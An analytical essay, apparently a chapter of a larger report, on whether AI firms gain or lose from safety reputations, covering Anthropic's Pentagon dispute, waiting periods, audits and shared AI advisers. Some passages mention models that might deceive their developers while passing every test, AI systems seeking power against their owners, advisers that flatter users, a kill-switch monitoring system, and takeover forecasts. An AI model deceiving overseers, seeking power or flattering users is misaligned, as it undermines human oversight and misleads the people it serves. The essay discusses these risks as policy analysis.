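Anthropic is a useful test because it presents itself as safety-minded and sells mainly to businesses. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, so caution did not prevent very fast growth. But Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed its lead over OpenAI in June largely to its early focus on business customers.

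Businesses care about some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and made-up answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Futurum sells research and advice about technology, so it benefits when businesses find these choices difficult. These figures are also about obstacles to using AI, and a business that worries about made-up answers may still choose its supplier by price.

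Businesses' spending records suggest that price matters a great deal to them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on data from 70,000 companies. By August, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale, had never accounted for more than about 11% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors mainly attributed this to its high price and to older models' ability to do most of the work. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic.

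The data come from Ramp, a payments firm that also sells software for controlling company spending. Its customers may be unusually careful about costs, and reports of expensive AI help advertise its services. The 11% is also a share of spending on Anthropic's own products, so it does not show how much business Anthropic won from rivals. Customers who chose an older Claude model may have trusted Anthropic as much as before but decided that its best model was not worth the price.

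Security concerns seem to have mattered less. In June the White House made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 over national security, then allowed it to return, but analysts and investors told the Financial Times that price and performance still influenced customers more. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on the unpopular models mentioned earlier and on problems with how Fable retains data.

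Caution can also drive customers away. In November Anthropic told investors that customers it had caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue so far that year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its sales. Not all of the lost sales would be due to safety, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone. Anthropic's strict biological safeguards may also lead biologists to prefer a rival's model when Claude refuses to answer their harmless questions. Because people like agreeable AI, they may also avoid an AI adviser that often objects.

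None of this evidence separates the effect of a reputation for safety on customers' choices from the effects of capability, reliability and price. A better test would be a sudden change in a company's reputation for safety while its product and prices stayed the same.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Something close to that test happened in February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from a court opinion. Anthropic let the Department of War use Claude for national security, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

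President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", meaning that using it in the department's systems could endanger national security. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Many people sided with Anthropic. Within days of the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some people announced they were cancelling ChatGPT. Claude was no better or cheaper than a week earlier, so Anthropic's principles, or the publicity about them, must have attracted many of these users. However, downloading a free app takes very little commitment. People were also responding to Anthropic's position on weapons and surveillance, which is different from how thoroughly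 it tests its models.

Military contractors, however, had a reason to drop Anthropic. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic still grew rapidly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

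The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California found that it was "unlawful retaliation" and that Claude did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

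On 25 September, in a parallel case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. It argued, among other things, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

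Anthropic also expects its views on AI safety to cause political trouble beyond this dispute. In its prospectus, it warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The government could investigate the company, enforce rules against it more strictly than against rivals, or treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions. But Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

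A government can therefore make a reputation for safety hurt a company in ways that an ordinary customer cannot, because the government also writes and enforces the rules. But Anthropic got into this dispute by refusing a customer's demand. A company that quietly delayed a faulty product would probably not provoke the same reaction, so the dispute is weak evidence about how much a company loses by heeding an adviser's objection.

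### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" rests on the broader claim that a reputation for safety can change how rivals behave. According to Constantin, Amodei told Calvin that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry" by building AI responsibly.

Recruitment is an important part of the argument. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that many researchers had joined Anthropic because of its interpretability work. He encouraged them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and other companies later set up their own interpretability teams.

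Recruits may respond to safety more than customers do because they know more about it. A researcher may see within weeks that their company is cutting corners, and friends at other companies will soon hear about it. In Shapiro's formula, this shortens the time before discovery. A company that loses good researchers after a few months has a much stronger reason to be careful than one that would lose customers only after a rare accident. But researchers also care about pay, computing power and colleagues, so a careful company that falls too far behind will struggle to recruit.

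It is hard to know how often rivals copied Anthropic to compete for recruits, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the explanation that credits his company. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and at a summit in Seoul that month, 16 AI companies promised to publish them. Interpretability also became more useful as models improved, which gave companies another reason to work on it.

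If rivals copy a safety practice, the first company to adopt it no longer stands out. Amodei acknowledged this in the interview but said it was good for the industry. It is a drawback for a leader who wants a lasting commercial advantage, but it helps one who fears losing a race, because rivals who adopt the same precautions also take on the expense and delay. Companies will probably first copy the practices that require little money or time. An interpretability team uses a small part of a large laboratory's budget, while a six-week delay could make the laboratory lose its lead.

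### Safety that customers notice and safety that they do not

If Arden's payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the customer notices quickly and may switch to Brook. The same is true of made-up answers and leaked data. Buyers can compare products on these faults, pay more for the better one and complain if it fails. Arden can therefore expect its reputation to offset part of the cost of deliberating when its adviser objects to such a fault.

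Customers cannot easily tell when a model has become slightly less likely to help someone build a biological weapon. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them. Even Anthropic cannot measure the remaining danger precisely, so a business comparing suppliers probably cannot either.

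Customers also have little reason to pay for this kind of safety. Suppose a precaution costs an AI company $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. On average, it saves the world $1 billion a year, which is ten times its cost but only about 12 cents for each of eight billion people. If the company has a million customers, each would have to pay an extra $100 a year for 12 cents' worth of protection. Even a customer who cares about everyone else might refuse, because one subscription hardly affects whether the company can afford the precaution.

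Some precautions protect both customers and the public, and a company can sell them as reliability. Better security makes it harder to steal customers' data or a model's weights, and training a model to follow instructions more faithfully could reduce both everyday mistakes and dangerous ones. But a company cannot sell a long pause this way when an adviser recommends it because a model might be deceiving its developers. If the model passes every test customers would run, they will see only that the product is late.

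## Arrangements that lower the price of heeding advice

A company that can't pass the cost of a long pause on to its customers may be able to shorten the pause or get its rivals to pause too. Leaders can prepare for objections in advance, and governments can slow every competitor at once. Researchers have also suggested giving rivals the same advice, or letting AI systems compete while people deliberate.

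### Asking before the race reaches the decision

Suppose a company called Arden plans to release an agent on 1 June that files companies' tax returns. The chief executive doesn't consult her AI adviser until that day, and it objects because the agent has made some unexplained errors. Acting on the objection delays the release by six weeks: one to call a board meeting, two to hire an auditor, one to design tests and two to run them. Arden learns nothing new about the product in the first four weeks.

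She could instead ask the adviser in March what test results would make it object. The board could then agree on a trigger, such as unexplained errors in more than one test return in 10,000, and on a response, in which the auditor would run the two weeks of tests while 200 firms used the agent and an accountant checked every return. If Arden hires the auditor and designs the tests in the spring, an objection on 1 June delays the general release by two weeks instead of six, with the same tests and standard. If Arden runs the tests in May, it loses no time unless they find a fault.

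Shortening a delay can also change whether a firm should heed an objection. Arden was better off overriding the objection to its payroll agent when a delay cost $40 million. If preparation had cut the delay and its cost by two-thirds, Arden should have heeded the same objection.

OpenAI has prepared a way to stop its own research tasks quickly. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a central system called Control Room tracks what models are doing in the company's research environment. When managers decide to stop a task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, research tasks using frontier models also stop. The system saves time only after managers have decided to stop, and a month-long interruption still delays the research by a month.

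Preparation helps less when nobody foresaw the problem. Germany's planners had prepared thoroughly by 1914, but for too few situations. A leader may also abandon a trigger under pressure. If Brook announces its own tax agent in May, Arden's chief executive may decide that five errors in 10,000 are acceptable after all. She would find it harder to act on that decision if the board had given the auditor the power to hold back the release.

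No company can prepare this carefully for every decision. Suppose Arden's managers face 40 significant decisions in a quarter, and its only review team needs five working days for each. Reviewing them all would take more than nine months. If only four would be hard to reverse, the team can review those in 20 working days, and the managers can spend an hour with the adviser on each of the others.

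Sorting decisions this way can go wrong because some steps are harder to undo than they look. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT at any time, but it could not have undone Google's rush to respond. Small steps can also add up to something hard to undo. A customer can easily disconnect Arden's agent from one account, but perhaps could not easily remove the agent after a year of connecting it to everything.

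### Rules that slow every competitor

Preparation cannot remove the cost of a delay that is really necessary. A common rule can, if it delays Arden's rivals as well.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The text leaves open whether these steps could become law, but it includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'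 AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps.

The accord could make warnings harder to ignore, because a board committee with an auditor's report needs a reason to overrule it. But a company that delays a model because of an audit still falls behind one that doesn't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing laboratories that use 5% of their computing power for safety. In this model, if audits led them to use 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the laboratories would also speed up by raising the share they use to make models more capable from 50% to 75%.

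Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help improve later ones. The wait would limit speed directly, and a regulator could extend it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei published the proposal, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A company that waits alone therefore faces rivals that are already using AI to improve AI.

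Suppose two laboratories finish equally capable models on 1 March, and the law requires them to wait 60 days before using the models for research. If an adviser at one laboratory recommends 45 days of testing first, the laboratory loses no research time by following the advice, because both laboratories have to wait until 30 April anyway. If the adviser recommends 90 days, the laboratory loses 30 days to its rival instead of 90. The rule does not help if the adviser also wants to delay the release to customers, because the wait covers only research.

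A waiting period also leaves the laboratories in the same order. Whoever finishes training first finishes waiting first, so each laboratory still has a reason to rush its training. Research also continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait like Anthropic's by 37 days. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

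Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November proposed limits on ability instead of time. According to InfoQ, the first of its two principles would cap how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raise the cap as safety, security and alignment improved. The second would require developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold in a series. Altman and Brockman wanted to prevent one company from pushing ahead and forcing more careful companies to follow.

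Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested defining the thresholds by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's internal test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began solving one open mathematical problem after another. Under his plan, companies would agree on a figure in advance and promise not to go below it until their methods for monitoring models had reached a stated milestone. This is a trigger like Arden's, but for a whole industry. One weakness is that perplexity mainly tracks pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

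Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law. American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal, whatever their purpose. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that Justice Department guidance applies this more lenient test to qualifying joint ventures and to standard-setting. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A private agreement to hold back new models for 60 days would be riskier, because a court might see it as a restriction on output. A law that required the wait would largely avoid the problem, because the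 companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

But it also matters who writes the law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, accuses Anthropic of trying to burden smaller competitors. According to Sacks, a sample bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's most advanced models use. A startup that adapted a free model of that size would need audits and outside evaluators. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on the leading companies. Congress could settle the dispute by setting a higher threshold, such as the 10²⁶ that California and New York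 use, while keeping the waiting period.

A common rule could also arrive too late. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to take over much of AI research in 2027 and thinks a slowdown may be necessary within 6 to 12 months. He therefore recommends lobbying the companies and California. He would turn to Congress or the Trump administration only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack changed the politics.

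### What outside evaluators can check

A company that secretly breaks a shared rule gains more than it would in an open race, because its rivals are holding back. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause in June 2026, it said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American.

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators with an employee's access can read internal messages, question staff and examine records of how the company's chips have been used. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If a law limited companies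 to 1.5 times their historical speed, an estimate this uncertain could not establish whether Anthropic was obeying it.

A waiting period is easier to check, since evaluators only need to find out whether a particular model did a certain kind of research before a set date. Some cases would still be hard to judge. Anthropic's version lets a new model work on safety research once the company has confirmed that the model is safe, but a better method of training a model to follow instructions may also make it more capable. Jurkovic wants outside assessors to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power. The last measurement would help reveal whether a laboratory was disguising ordinary research as safety work.

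Evaluators can also help a company's leader. If Arden's chief executive knew from a trusted source that Brook had stopped, she would no longer have to guess whether a delay would cost $20 million or $40 million. But evaluators can tell her this only if Brook admits them too, and companies can currently refuse. Amodei wants legislation to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

American legislation would not give anyone access to laboratories in China. Anthropic loosely modelled its idea of international checks on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, where they could count and measure missiles as they left. Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they cannot show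 whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A government could admit inspectors to its known laboratories and still train a model in an undeclared data centre or on chips rented in a third country. It could also hide a better training method, because a method has no physical form to inspect.

The two governments took a small step in September when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Such a channel helps after something has gone wrong, but neither government can use it to confirm that the other has slowed down. Days after the agreement, Trump explained why he was reluctant to cooperate further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

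Amodei would combine limits at home with strict chip export controls, so that China had less computing power to help it catch up. Lifland thinks this cannot gain enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He recommends pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

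### Giving rivals the same advice

Goldhaber proposes that rival governments might slow down together if each heard the same warning from an AI adviser it trusted. The advisers would need reliable ways of finding the truth and enough common ground for each side to trust the other's reasoning. They could then help governments see that a runaway race was bad for everyone, and suggest hardware and institutions to check that nobody was cheating.

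Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's games, described earlier, suggest when this could work. In the final version, a state should hold back if the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in three. If shared advice raised each government's estimate of that chance from 20% to 50%, both would switch from racing to waiting. In the first version, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so learning that the rival was ready to wait would not help. The advisers would first have to convince both governments that winning was worth less, or racing was more dangerous, than they believed.

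Two warnings are also more convincing than one if the advisers are independent. If plans for faster AI development were dangerous as often as products like Arden's payroll agent are flawed, and the advisers were as reliable as Arden's, one objection would mean a 31% chance of danger. Objections from two independently built advisers would raise it to 64%. If both governments use the same model, the second objection adds nothing. Beijing would also have good reason to distrust a warning from an American company's model, especially a warning to slow down.

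Goldhaber lists many of the difficulties himself. Advisers may flatter their users and reinforce what each government already believes. AI companies have an incentive to make their advisers play down AI's dangers, and *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* adds that they could train such concerns out of a model. Governments may be unable to check whether advice about an unprecedented situation is sound. Every developer will claim that its adviser is truthful, and building a trustworthy adviser may take longer than building a more powerful one. Goldhaber also insists that nobody should build an adviser to promote a particular policy, even a pause, because people would then have no reason to trust it.

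Different advisers and users may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. According to the essay, a stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma if some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. Shared advice can make it easier to agree on a common rule, but governments would still need a way to check that their rivals were following it.

### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

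Paul Christiano worried about removing competition entirely, and has instead proposed separating it from deliberation. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who want time to work out what they value and settle their disagreements. They could agree to stop competing until they have finished, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because either could give one of them an advantage. Under Christiano's alternative, each hands the competition to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Alice and Bob can then deliberate for as long as they like and decide later how the AI systems should use what those systems have gained.

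If this worked, the deliberation penalty for such questions would fall to zero. This requires AI systems that do what their owners intend and can protect those owners from the effects of the competition. If Alice can compete only by building AI systems that seek power for themselves, they may compete with her too. Alice and Bob also need AI systems of similar quality. If better AI systems let Alice's wealth grow by 20% a year while Bob's grows by 15%, her share of their combined wealth rises from half to 70% in 20 years.

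Such a shift in power could spoil the deliberation before it ends. While neither knows who will win, Alice and Bob may both be glad to promise each other fair treatment. Once Alice is clearly winning, she has much less reason to do so. They could hurry to reach an agreement first, but then they would again be rushing their deliberation because of competition. Christiano suggests a quick minimal agreement to avoid learning who is ahead until they have negotiated the rest. He also considers having the winner's AI predict what the two would have agreed to beforehand. He calls these ideas weird and does not claim to have a real solution.

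Persuasion worries him more. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't and they have to reconcile what they want. But each can mislead the other or exploit their fears, and whoever becomes smarter first will be better at it. That gives both a reason to hurry, perhaps by trusting AI systems they should not trust. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but they would learn less and might come back as enemies.

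The proposal also does little to help Arden's chief executive. She could let AI systems run the company while she considers what to do with its profits, but deciding whether to release a faulty product is part of competing. Arden has to wait while she thinks about it, unless she lets the AI's judgement replace hers. An AI company deciding whether to train a dangerous model has the same problem, and it must decide before anyone has the reliable AI systems that Christiano's plan requires.

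When Christiano first described his plan, he called pausing competition "a tall order" and offered separation as a stopgap. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he later called for such a pause, in November 2026, to last until alignment and security are much better. He predicted then that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.
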